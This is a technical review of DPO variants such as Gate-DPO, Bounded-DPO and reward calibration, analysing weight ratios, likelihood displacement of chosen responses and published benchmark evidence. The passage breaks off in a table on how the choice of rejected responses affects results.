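Suppose a 200-token rejected response starts with a geometric mean token probability of 0.15. As its log-likelihood falls, log ρ_l becomes more negative but G shrinks. Their product's contribution to the difference in the loss peaks at about 40 nats, after a fall of about 80 nats, and is only 28 after a fall of 150. If training differentiated through the gate, it would raise the response's likelihood once the fall passed about 80 nats. If G is held constant, training always pushes the likelihood down, but more weakly as G shrinks.

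As a result, the updates do not follow the gradient of the reported loss. That loss can rise because a gate has closed, even if the chosen response's likelihood has not changed, so developers cannot use it to check that likelihood as they can with the Bounded-DPO loss.

#### A smaller margin and a larger chosen weight

Because the gate is inside the margin, it also makes the chosen weight shrink more slowly than in DPO when the rejected log-likelihood falls.

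For a pair with the average changes in Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run, a fall of 11.90 nats for the chosen response and 26.35 for the rejected one, the weights at β = 0.1 would be:

| | Factor on log ρ_l | Margin | d_w | d_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1.45 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Token-level gate at its floor | 0.438 | −0.04 | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Sequence-level gate at its floor | 0.007 | −1.17 | 0.076 | 0.0005 |

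At the token-level floor, the rejected weight is slightly larger than in DPO. The gate cuts the rejected weight to 44% of the chosen weight, but the chosen weight is 2.7 times as large as in DPO. The gate reliably reduces k, the rejected weight relative to the chosen weight, but not the rejected weight itself.

Mouiche and Bahi call the slower decline of the chosen weight "delayed saturation". If the chosen response's probability does not change, DPO's chosen weight halves once the rejected log-likelihood has fallen by 11 nats. With the gate at 0.438, halving takes a fall of 25 nats, and at 0.007 it takes about 1,600. MinorDPO and DPO-Shift also delay saturation. Under MinorDPO, lowering the rejected response's probability below its reference value never reduces the chosen weight. Under DPO-Shift with f = 0.9, the weight halves after a fall of 12.2 nats, only slightly later than under DPO.

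#### Using the gate with other losses

Mouiche and Bahi also apply the gate to IPO, Cal-DPO and DPO-Shift. For DPO-Shift, the two factors multiply, so k = fG. Cal-DPO uses a squared term to pull the rejected log-ratio towards a target of −5. Multiplying the log-ratio by the gate inside the square would move the target to −5/G, which is −11 at the token-level floor and about −750 at the sequence-level floor. This would make an unlikely response even less likely. They instead multiply the whole squared term by the gate, which weakens the pull but leaves the target at −5.

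#### Where the gate fails

The gate depends only on the probability of the rejected response. A fluent response with an average token probability of 0.7 is far above the threshold. If it has 200 tokens, its log-likelihood must fall by 389 nats before the sequence-level gate reaches one half. Until the log-likelihood gets close to that point, Gate-DPO behaves like DPO, even if the chosen response is losing probability.

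The opposite problem occurs on prompts where every response is unlikely. Suppose the geometric mean is 0.05 for the rejected response and 0.03 for the chosen one, and both have the same length. The policy still prefers the wrong response, but the gate is at 0.08, so the model learns little more from the pair than to imitate the chosen response. Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge that the best threshold varies with the model and dataset.

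### Reward calibration: rescaling both gradients

Reward calibration, from Chen and colleagues, works with any loss that has a chosen and a rejected weight. During the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it multiplies the chosen gradient by a factor A and the rejected gradient by 1/A. The value of the loss stays the same.

The factor comes from the disentanglement band, the range of k in which the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise. Its centre, on a logarithmic scale, is

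k_centre = ‖s_w‖/‖s_l‖

The two pushes, d_w s_w and d_l s_l, have equal length at the centre of the band, so neither response dominates the update. From the centre, k can be wrong by a factor of up to 1/c in either direction, where c is again the cosine between the two gradients, and still stay inside the band. No other point leaves as much room for error in both directions.

To move k to the centre, the factor has to be

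A = √(k/k_centre)

Multiplying d_w by A and dividing d_l by A divides their ratio by A², which leaves k_centre. The product of the two weights does not change. In the entanglement example, DPO has k = 1 and the centre is 0.5, so A = 1.41:

| | d_w | d_l | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | −2.80 | 2.60 |
| Calibrated DPO | 1.41 | 0.71 | +0.57 | −1.13 | 1.70 |

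In code, the method replaces the chosen log-likelihood z_w with

A · z_w + (1 − A) · stop(z_w)

where stop returns its input but has a slope of zero. The sum equals z_w, so the margin and the loss are the same as before, but its slope is A. The rejected log-likelihood gets the same treatment with 1/A.

Reward calibration does not change the margin, so it lacks the gate's delaying effect. If a large fall in the rejected response's probability has saturated the DPO loss, both weights are small, and A can only shift the balance between them.

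#### Estimating the factor

The exact lengths of the gradients would require a backward pass through the whole model for each response. Chen and colleagues approximate them in four steps:

1. Compute the gradients of the two log-likelihoods for the output layer only. If training adjusts small added matrices (adapters) rather than the full model, use the last of those instead.
2. Take the logarithms of the two lengths and of the weights d_w and d_l, and update a moving average of each.
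3. Use the averages to estimate k and k_centre, and from these compute A.
4. Clip A so that the calibrated k stays within a factor of 1/c of the estimated centre, where c is the cosine for the current batch.

The averages are necessary because the lengths vary greatly from pair to pair, but they make A reflect recent pairs in general. For DPO, whose k is always 1, the calibrated k is roughly the typical recent value of ‖s_w‖/‖s_l‖. Chen and colleagues write that clipping keeps the ratio inside the current batch's band, but their formula centres the allowed range on the moving average. A pair with an unusually long rejected response can therefore receive a k above its band, and its chosen response can still lose probability.

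The band has two other limitations. When c is close to 1, the band is narrow, so small errors matter. Even at the exact centre, each response moves at only 1 − c times the speed its own push would produce alone, so training on nearly identical responses makes little progress.

Reward calibration does not end suppression either. At the centre of the band, the rejected response's probability always falls if c is below 1. As its tokens become unlikely, its gradient tends to get longer, which lowers k. But the gradient with respect to a token's logits cannot be longer than √2, so this effect levels off. After that, only the base loss reduces the rejected weight.

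### The weight ratios compared

The table gives k for a rejected response of 200 tokens with an average (geometric mean) token probability of 0.7. This corresponds to a log-likelihood of −71 nats under the reference policy. The columns show k at the reference likelihood and after the log-likelihood has fallen, with the fall spread evenly over the tokens:

| Method | At reference | 1 nat below | 5 nats below | 20 nats below |
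|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MinorDPO | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Calibrated DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.000000002 |

The token-level gate's 10% quantile starts at 0.05. In calibrated DPO, the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one throughout. MinorDPO's first entry depends on the code, as described above.

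Bounded-DPO, the mixture loss of Cho and colleagues, is a smooth version of MinorDPO's cutoff. At λ = 0.5, its weight ratio is σ(log ρ_l), which equals one half where MinorDPO's drops from 1 to 0. Once the rejected response's log-probability is five nats below the reference, the two methods are nearly identical. The other methods barely respond even to a fall of 20 nats, which lowers the average token probability from 0.70 to 0.63.

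Bounded-DPO still differs usefully from MinorDPO in the entanglement example, where the rejected response settles 0.85 nats below its reference probability under Bounded-DPO but hovers around it under MinorDPO.

### Relative and absolute limits

MinorDPO and Bounded-DPO compare the rejected response with its own likelihood under the reference policy. Gate-DPO looks at the response's current token probabilities and ignores the reference policy when it sets the gate. The difference becomes clear if the starting probability or the length changes. For the sequence-level gate, k is:

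| Rejected response | At reference | 1 nat below | 5 nats below | 20 nats below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, average 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 tokens, average 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 10 tokens, average 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The figures for MinorDPO and Bounded-DPO would be the same in all three rows. DPO-Shift depends on neither kind of limit. Reward calibration depends on the probabilities indirectly, because unlikely tokens and longer responses tend to have larger gradients.

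Absolute and relative limits suit different causes of displacement. An absolute limit suits the squeezing effect because it can weaken the push on an already unlikely response from the first step. Gradient entanglement can lower the chosen response's probability even when the rejected response is fluent and likely. In that case, the absolute limit's gate stays open, but a relative limit takes effect within a few nats.

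The choice also matters when developers train in several rounds and use the latest policy as the new reference each time, because a relative limit resets with each new reference. In the entanglement example, Bounded-DPO would lower the rejected response's log-probability by another 0.85 nats in each round, whereas MinorDPO would hold it near its original value. An absolute limit carries over between rounds, because changing the reference policy does not change the response's token probabilities.

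Developers can combine the two. In the gated form of Bounded-DPO that Mouiche and Bahi propose, the weight ratio is the product

k = G · λρ_l/(λρ_l + 1 − λ)

so a small value of either factor is enough to weaken the push. For a fluent 200-token response, the mixture would do nearly all the work. For a response with an average token probability of 0.05, the gate would reduce the initial k from 0.5 to 0.04, before the response had moved at all.

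## Measured effects on likelihoods and task performance

Most methods that limit the influence of rejected responses keep the likelihood of chosen responses higher than DPO does. There is much less evidence that they also produce better models.

### Likelihoods after prolonged training

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, so that the long-run tendency of each loss would become visible:

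| Loss | Chosen likelihood | Rejected likelihood | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | fell | fell further | 372 |
| DPO+NLL | rose towards a probability of 1 | fell towards 0 | 347 |
| DPO-Positive | rose | fell | 240 |
| Bounded-DPO | rose | fell | 177 |

Bounded-DPO also lowered the NLL of the chosen responses in the training data, although its loss contains no NLL term. The method's low KL divergence is consistent with its weight on rejected responses shrinking after a few nats.

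However, a policy that moves less may also have learned less, and Cho and colleagues give no benchmark scores for these runs. They print each model's answer to one question, which is to solve X² + 3 = 12 for X. The Bounded-DPO model answered 3 or −3, after an incorrect intermediate step. The DPO-Positive model calculated 12 − 3 as 8 and ended with 0.8, and the DPO+NLL model started by dividing 12 by 15. One question is not enough to rank the methods, but these answers show that a model can make its chosen responses more likely and still fail at simple algebra.

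The same experiment tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses, which declined under DPO and stayed stable under Bounded-DPO. Cho and colleagues take the decline as a sign that probability moved to responses outside the data. But the combined probability of two long responses is tiny even before training, so nearly all the probability was already on other responses. The measure also can't distinguish a shift toward better responses from a shift toward worse ones.

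### Likelihoods after shorter training

Mouiche and Bahi compared more methods under gentler conditions. They trained Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, with a learning rate a hundredth of the one in the 100-epoch test. They then measured the average change in log-likelihood for preferred responses, including rephrasings, and for unrelated texts, such as answers to other prompts and randomly shuffled words. All changes are in nats, relative to the SFT model:

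| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO-Shift barely helped. IPO and Cal-DPO did much better by giving the log-ratios finite targets. Cal-DPO raised the likelihood of the chosen responses by 1.03 nats without any gate, and adding one increased the gain only to between 1.5 and 1.6 nats, so the gate helped in this test but was not necessary. All the methods that protected the chosen responses ended with a gap of 7.8 to 8.9 nats, compared with 14.45 for DPO.

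The column for unrelated texts is harder to interpret because it averages fluent answers with strings of shuffled words. Mouiche and Bahi regard values near zero as healthier because a large fall means that training suppressed text it had no reason to suppress. This makes sense for fluent answers, but shuffled words were already extremely unlikely, and making them even less likely does no harm.

DPO's effect on the likelihood of chosen responses also depends heavily on the model and the data. In further tests, Mouiche and Bahi trained four models on each of two datasets. On Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the chosen log-likelihood by 6.24 nats for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised LLaMA-7B's chosen log-likelihood by 1.13 nats. Gate-DPO raised the chosen likelihood in all eight combinations. The largest reported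 difference between the two methods was for Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, where the chosen log-likelihood fell by 7.33 nats under DPO and rose by 11.82 under Gate-DPO.

These tests also provide some support for the predicted delay in saturation. For Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, the average chosen weight shrank by 43.5% over the first 4,500 training examples under DPO and by about 25% under Gate-DPO. The gate slowed the decline in seven of the eight combinations. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where the chosen weight shrank by only 5% under DPO, so there was little decline to slow.

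Small differences between methods may not be reliable. Mouiche and Bahi tested different gate thresholds with the same model, dataset and training budget as in the main comparison, but the DPO baseline lost 4.84 nats instead of 11.90, and sequence-level Gate-DPO gained 3.50 instead of 1.17. Each method's change has the same sign in both tests, but the two DPO figures differ by seven nats, far more than the two-nat difference between IPO and Cal-DPO.

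### Bounded-DPO on benchmarks

For their main experiments, Cho and colleagues trained on the full UltraFeedback dataset and tested instruction following on IFEval. The total score averages four accuracies, which count either single instructions or whole prompts and apply either a strict or a lenient check. They also trained the smaller model on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, and tested it on GSM8K. The table adds the number of IFEval prompts, out of 541, on which each model passed the strict check for every instruction, calculated from the published percentages:

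| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | Prompts passed | IFEval, 7B | Prompts passed | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.03 | 89 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 25.25 | 101 | 72.73 | 362 | 27.45 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 107 | 73.53 | 369 | 26.91 |
| MinorDPO | 26.05 | 106 | – | – | – |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 109 | 72.46 | 364 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 115 | 74.28 | 376 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO had the highest score in every column. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it also beat three other preference losses, which scored between 25.71 and 26.57.

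The differences are small in absolute terms. At both model sizes, Bounded-DPO passed 14 more of the 541 prompts than DPO, a lead of 2.6 percentage points. A single model's score has a standard error of about two points. Because both models answered the same prompts, a lead of 14 is significant at the usual 5% level only if one model passed and the other failed on no more than about 50 prompts. Cho and colleagues do not report how often the models disagreed. On GSM8K, the lead was 33 of 1,319 test problems.

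The three comparisons are more convincing together than separately. If we treat them as independent, and treat the two models' answers within each comparison as independent samples, the combined result is almost exactly at the 5% significance threshold. This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of test questions. Retraining a model with a different random seed would also change the scores, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once.

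Their tuning may also have favoured Bounded-DPO. They tried two learning rates for every method and reported the best combination of learning rate and number of epochs. This treats the methods equally, although all the scores are somewhat inflated if they chose the combination by its benchmark results. But DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive used fixed settings (α = 1 and P = 5). Bounded-DPO's reported λ of 0.5 was also the best value in a separate test on the same two benchmarks, so the method had one more chance to benefit from a lucky run.

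Bounded-DPO passed nine more prompts than MinorDPO. That could reflect its gentler cutoff, but a lead this small could easily be due to chance.

Neither Mouiche and Bahi nor Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained models with Bounded-DPO, though both groups used other variants of DPO. All the benchmark results above come from the group that proposed Bounded-DPO.

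### How sensitive the results are to λ

In a separate test, Cho and colleagues varied only λ and gave DPO the same configuration as Bounded-DPO. Bounded-DPO beat DPO on both IFEval and GSM8K at every λ they tried, and 0.5 gave the best results overall. They conclude that 0.5 is a good default and that the method works for a range of values.

The result is encouraging for developers who can't tune λ. If the method worked only near 0.5, results from one small model would be little help in choosing λ for another model. However, every value of λ is compared with the same DPO run, so the comparisons are not independent evidence for the method. If that run happened to turn out badly, all the Bounded-DPO runs would look good.

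There is also no theoretical reason to expect the same λ to be best for every model and dataset, because the disentanglement band depends on the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them, which vary. Both tests of λ used the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the published results for the 7-billion-parameter model include only λ = 0.5.

### Win rates for Gate-DPO and DPO-Shift

Mouiche and Bahi used GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 to judge response quality on 30 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, the judge compared a response from a model trained with a gate to one from its counterpart trained without a gate, and chose the one closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated model's win rate ranged from 52.0% to 68.7% across all 32 combinations of judge, model, base loss and gate type.

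With 30 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so most of these results are compatible with no difference. Running each comparison twice did not add much information, because the second run used the same prompts and random seeds. The 32 combinations also share those prompts and many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The reported figures also don't quite match the description, because two runs of 30 either/or judgements can give a win rate of 51.7% or 53.3% but not 52.0%.

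The criterion can favor a useless response because its topic is close to the reference's. Both DPO and Gate-DPO models often got stuck in loops after the short training. When a prompt asked what the sea looks like from the beach, the DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. GPT-5.4 preferred this to the Gate-DPO model's reply, which explained how to photograph a piece of paper and build a 3D model. Mouiche and Bahi call the study a pilot and leave standard benchmarks and human evaluation to future work.

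Yang and colleagues report that DPO-Shift outperforms DPO on MT-Bench and in their own win-rate comparison. Mouiche and Bahi measured a small improvement in chosen likelihood, which suggests that any gain in performance need not come from preventing displacement. DPO-Shift also changes how strongly the model learns the text that the chosen and rejected responses share.

### Reward calibration on benchmarks

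Chen and colleagues tested reward calibration, which rescales the chosen and rejected gradients, with seven losses on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, averaging the scores on six benchmarks. These are the changes in the average after they added calibration:

| Base loss | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +12.18 | +0.48 |
| DDRO | +19.81 | −0.05 |
| DIL-BCE | −0.05 | +1.33 |
| DIL-LSIF | +0.15 | +0.23 |
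| SimPO | +0.01 | +0.26 |
| CPO | +0.39 | +0.01 |
| TI-DPO | 0.00 | +0.11 |

SimPO, CPO and TI-DPO are other preference losses, and all depend on a margin between the two responses. Apart from the two large gains on Mistral-7B, only one change exceeds half a point.

The large gains need a closer look because, without calibration, the DPO and DDRO models had identical scores on three benchmarks: 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, 29.12 on BBH and 22.70 on ARC. Models trained with different losses are unlikely to score identically unless both failed in the same way, for example by giving the same answer to every multiple-choice question. The ARC score is also slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

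On GSM8K, however, the DPO model scored 37.60, about the same as the models trained with other losses, and calibration raised this only to 38.21. Its scores on MATH and on MUSR, a test of multistep reasoning, changed by less than a quarter of a point. Almost all of the 12.18 gain therefore comes from the three benchmarks with the identical scores. Calibration may have prevented a partial collapse, but a problem in the evaluation could produce the same pattern. Either way, the gain does not show how much calibration improves a DPO run that works.

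The results for the smaller Pythia-2.8B are more convincing. DPO's average score on four benchmarks was 26.91 without calibration and between 28.43 and 28.95 with it, across five settings of the moving average that calibration uses. Most of the improvement came from gains of 3.4 to 4.3 points on ARC and 2.5 to 3.7 points on MUSR. However, all five runs are again compared with a single baseline run.

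On AlpacaEval 2, the calibrated DPO model beat the uncalibrated one in 70.56% of comparisons judged by DeepSeek V3.2. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the result was almost the same. For DIL-BCE, which already kept its weight ratio inside the band, the win rate was 51.43%. This pattern fits the theory, since calibration should help most when the original loss has the wrong balance.

The learning rate is one reason for caution. Chen and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ for Pythia-2.8B but 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral-7B and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen2.5-7B, although they trained small adapters rather than the full model in all three cases. An imbalance between the gradients can do more damage at the higher rate. The very low rates may explain why most of the 7-billion-parameter models scored nearly the same regardless of the loss.

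### A separate test of reward calibration

Cai and colleagues tested reward calibration on programming, where software can check whether an answer is correct. They first fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 problems. For preference training, they used 24,248 other problems, each with a correct GPT-4o solution as the chosen response and a program that failed at least one test as the rejected response. The rejected programs came from a 3-billion-parameter model, the original 14-billion-parameter model, or the fine-tuned model, which was also the reference policy.

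For 512 of the prompts, they recorded the changes in log-likelihood. They measured the share of correct solutions on 5,000 held-out problems:

| Source of rejected responses | Loss | Change in chosen (nats) | Change in rejected (nats) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | DPO | −10.2 | −63.5 | 64.34 |
| 3B model | calibrated DPO | −5.9 | −54.0 | 64.34 |
| Original 14B model | DPO | −8.2 | −44.4 | 61.96 |
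| Original 14B model | calibrated DPO | −5.7 | −39.0 | 62.52 |
| 14B model after SFT | DPO | −6.8 | −16.3 | 63.32 |
| 14B model after SFT | calibrated DPO | −11.7 | −22.5 | 62.16 |

When the rejected responses came from the 3-billion-parameter model, calibration reduced the fall in the log-likelihood of the chosen responses by more than four nats, but the score didn't change. When they came from the original 14-billion-parameter model, calibration reduced the fall by 2.5 nats and the score rose by about half a point. When they came from the reference policy itself, calibration made the fall larger and the score dropped by 1.16 points.

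The scores move in roughly the direction expected if protecting the chosen response helped, but the effect is small, and each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. On BigCodeBench-Complete, another programming benchmark, calibration lowered the average success rate for all three sources by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

Calibration may have backfired in one case because it gives more weight to whichever response has the shorter gradient. A model usually assigns high probability to the tokens of its own responses, which makes their gradients short. In line with this, Cai and colleagues found that the average gradient per token was about half as long for the reference policy's own rejected responses as for those of the 3-billion-parameter model. Calibration would then increase the weight on the rejected response and reduce the weight on the chosen one.

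Even with calibration, the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by an average of 5.7 to 11.7 nats, although under the theory for a single pair it should not fall at the centre of the band. The theory leaves out the effect of training on other pairs, and calibration uses approximate gradient lengths from the output layer.

Some of the fall may also be harmless. The model had just learned from GPT-4o's solutions, so the chosen responses probably resembled its own output. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out that the average log-likelihood of such responses has to fall when the policy changes, whether the change is good or bad.

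### Does a higher chosen likelihood mean a better model?

Cai and colleagues compared rejected responses from different models. Those from the 3-billion-parameter model lowered the chosen likelihood by 10.2 nats, compared with 8.2 for those from the original 14-billion-parameter model, but the model trained on them solved 2.4 percentage points more problems. These results offer little support for the idea that displacement is the main limit on DPO's performance, which would imply that models that preserve the chosen likelihood perform better.

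In another comparison by Cai and colleagues, the chosen likelihood fell by 6.7 nats when the rejected responses came from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 6.8 nats when they came from the reference policy. When they sampled four solutions to each problem, the model trained with the smaller model's responses succeeded 62.5% of the time, and the one trained with the reference policy's responses succeeded 58.2% of the time. Across all sources of rejected responses, the correlation between the average change in chosen likelihood and the gain in performance was 0.02.

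An average can hide differences between prompts. The average fall was larger with the 3-billion-parameter model's responses than with the original 14-billion-parameter model's, but more of the chosen responses stayed at least as likely as before (12.5% compared with 9.6%). A smaller number of very large falls must have pulled the average down. The share of preserved responses predicted the gain in performance better than the average did, with a correlation of 0.51. But the paper gives the number of runs as six in one place and seven in another, and with so few runs a correlation has to be at least about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

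Changing the source of the rejected responses also changes what the model learns to avoid, so these correlations cannot isolate the effect of the chosen likelihood. The calibration test also showed little benefit, and it comes closer to isolating this effect because it keeps the data fixed and changes only the balance of the gradients.

Training only on the chosen responses raises their likelihood without also training against rejected ones. After the first round of SFT, the 14-billion-parameter model of Cai and colleagues solved 60.2% of the problems on average over four attempts. More SFT on the chosen responses from the preference data raised this to 60.9%, while DPO with rejected responses from the 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 62.6%. DPO with the model's own responses lowered it to 58.2%. Learning from rejected responses can therefore help more than further SFT, even though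 the chosen responses become less likely, but it can also reduce performance.

Methods that directly support the chosen response also had mixed results. In Cho and colleagues' test, DPO+NLL solved seven fewer GSM8K problems than DPO. Pang and colleagues had earlier found a gain of more than 11 percentage points from the same kind of term, using pairs built from GSM8K's own training problems. DPO-Positive beat DPO on IFEval with the smaller model but scored slightly below it with the larger one.

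Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a higher likelihood of the better responses, or a larger likelihood gap between better and worse ones, does not necessarily improve a model and can make it worse. Models that gave the better responses a higher likelihood tended to memorise factual patterns better. A slightly lower likelihood was associated with more varied output, which helped the models generalise to new situations.

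Shi and colleagues also identified two warning signs that the likelihood of chosen responses has fallen too far. One is a fall in the entropy of the most likely next tokens, which means the model is concentrating on fewer options. The other is a fall in the total probability of those tokens, which means less likely tokens are gaining probability.

### Harm to particular behaviours

Displacement does little to lower scores on programming benchmarks, because a problem usually has many correct solutions. If GPT-4o's program becomes less likely and another correct program takes its place, the score does not change. The same is true of most open-ended questions, but not of cases where the chosen response represents a specific behaviour and the nearest alternatives do the opposite. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training a model to prefer refusals more than halved its refusal rate on unsafe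 requests, because the probability moved to answers that complied.

An average over a broad benchmark could easily miss such a change, because a model might lose a behaviour that matters in 1% of conversations while improving slightly in the other 99%. Cai and colleagues found a possible sign of this in their programming tests. Out of 5,000 problems, the model could solve between 215 and 324 before preference training but not afterwards, depending on the rejected responses. Runs that better preserved the likelihood of the chosen responses had fewer of these losses, with a correlation of −0.72, but did not solve more new problems. Preserving that likelihood may therefore do more to protect existing abilities than to add new ones, although there were too few runs to be sure.

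IFEval, GSM8K and the programming tests do not measure whether a model still refuses unsafe requests. Mouiche and Bahi say they have not yet evaluated the balance between safety and helpfulness. A developer who uses preference pairs to teach refusals would need to sample responses to unsafe prompts before and after training, whichever loss they choose.

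## How much the choice of rejected responses matters

The losses discussed so far change how hard training pushes against a rejected response. Developers can also change the response itself, for instance by sampling it from a weaker model. A loss that limits the rejected response's influence gives up little if this choice hardly affects the trained model, but it may discard something useful if the choice matters a lot.

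Published results seem to conflict. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works, and that the rejected responses matter much less. But when Cai and colleagues varied only the rejected responses, accuracy on programming problems changed by more than four percentage points.

### The optimum for a given dataset

Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss without assuming that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let π_w(y | x) be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l(y | x) the distribution of rejected ones. If developers draw the two responses in a pair independently, the optimum is

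π_DPO(y | x) ∝ (π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

To see why, take two responses, a and b. They appear with a as the winner in proportion to π_w(a)π_l(b), and with b as the winner in proportion to π_w(b)π_l(a). The share of these pairs that a wins is therefore

σ(log[π_w(a)/π_l(a)] − log[π_w(b)/π_l(b)])

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log(π_w/π_l) as the reward, and substituting it into the formula for the ideal policy gives the result. Independence rarely holds exactly, because a judge usually picks the winner after seeing both responses.

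Under this formula, the choice of rejected responses can matter little. Suppose that 90% of the chosen responses are good, 9% fair and 1% bad, while the rejected ones are 10% good, 50% fair and 40% bad. The ratio π_w/π_l is 9 for good responses and at most 0.18 for the others. At β = 0.1, DPO raises these ratios to the tenth power, so the optimal policy almost always gives good responses. Replacing the rejected responses with worse ones (10% good, 30% fair and 60% bad) leaves the ratio for good responses at 9 and hardly changes the optimal policy.

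But the formula treats π_w and π_l symmetrically. Doubling a response's frequency among the chosen responses has the same effect as halving its frequency among the rejected ones. At β = 0.1, either change multiplies the response's relative probability by 1,024. If 89% of the rejected responses were good, the ratio for good responses would be about 1, and DPO would learn almost nothing from the data. The formula therefore gives no general reason to expect the chosen responses to matter more. It implies that the rejected responses matter most when they resemble the chosen ones.

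Pan and colleagues also base their argument on coverage. They prove that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, so the data has to include good responses before DPO can promote them. Kim and colleagues prove the same. Both proofs assume that training adjusts each response's probability separately. But a language model's responses share parameters, so training on similar responses can make a good response more likely even if it is not in the data.

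### When DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning

In one version of online DPO, the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes a new rejected response at each step. Pan and colleagues show that this is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen responses.

The argument rests on a property of any probability distribution. If we sample responses from a policy and average the gradients of their log-probabilities, the result is zero:

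Σ π_θ(y | x) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = Σ ∇π_θ(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

For example, suppose a policy assigns probability 0.8 to response a and 0.2 to response b, and each step pushes down whichever response the policy samples. Under the softmax rule from the discussion of squeezing, the logit of a falls by 0.2 in 80% of the steps and rises by 0.8 in the other 20%, so its average change is zero.

When the margin is close to zero, the DPO weight σ(−m) is roughly 1/2 − m/4. The constant part gives every sampled response the same downward push, and these pushes cancel on average. The part that depends on the margin pushes harder on responses that have gained probability since training began, which acts as a KL penalty. Together, these give

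∇L_DPO ≈ (β/2) · ∇[NLL of the chosen response + (β/2) · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)]

At β = 0.1, the penalty has a factor of only 0.05, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the SFT term.

The approximation holds only if margins are small and developers use every sample as a rejected response, whatever its quality. If they keep only incorrect samples, the gradients from the rejected responses no longer cancel. The average gradient of the incorrect answers' log-probabilities is the gradient of the log of their total probability, so training against them directly lowers the chance of a wrong answer, at least in the first step.

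Pan and colleagues compared SFT on the best available responses with online DPO, using Tülu 3 8B, a Llama model that had been through SFT but not preference training. On UltraFeedback prompts, SFT scored 35.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and online DPO scored 37.6. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0. The methods differed by less than one point on each of four other benchmarks.

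### Varying one response at a time

The main experiments of Pan and colleagues start from the same model. For each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses from several sources and ranked them with a reward model. They then paired the best response with each of the other four, and the worst response with each of the other four, and ran DPO with β = 0.1. Each score is an average over three random seeds:

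| Benchmark | Before DPO | Best chosen, rejected varied | Worst rejected, chosen varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 12.7 | 33.6–36.5 | 25.8–36.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 58.6–62.2 | 56.1–62.2 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.5–64.8 | 61.4–64.8 |
| IFEval | 74.3 | 76.0–77.4 | 75.8–77.4 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.0–80.8 | 78.6–80.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, changing the chosen response moved the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. The chosen responses had the larger effect even though they varied less in quality, with average reward scores that ranged over 4.0 points, compared with 5.3 for the rejected responses.

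The difference is much smaller on the other benchmarks. On GSM8K, each kind of change moved the score by 1.8 points, and on IFEval the two changes moved it by 1.6 and 1.4 points. The evidence that the quality of chosen responses matters more therefore comes mainly from a benchmark of open-ended answers.

Replacing the chosen response also changes the gap in quality between the two responses. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues built further datasets from the same prompts. When they kept the gap roughly constant and improved the chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 7.1 points for small gaps and 8.7 for large ones. When they kept the chosen responses and swapped only the rejected ones, a wider gap added much less:

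| Average reward of chosen | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
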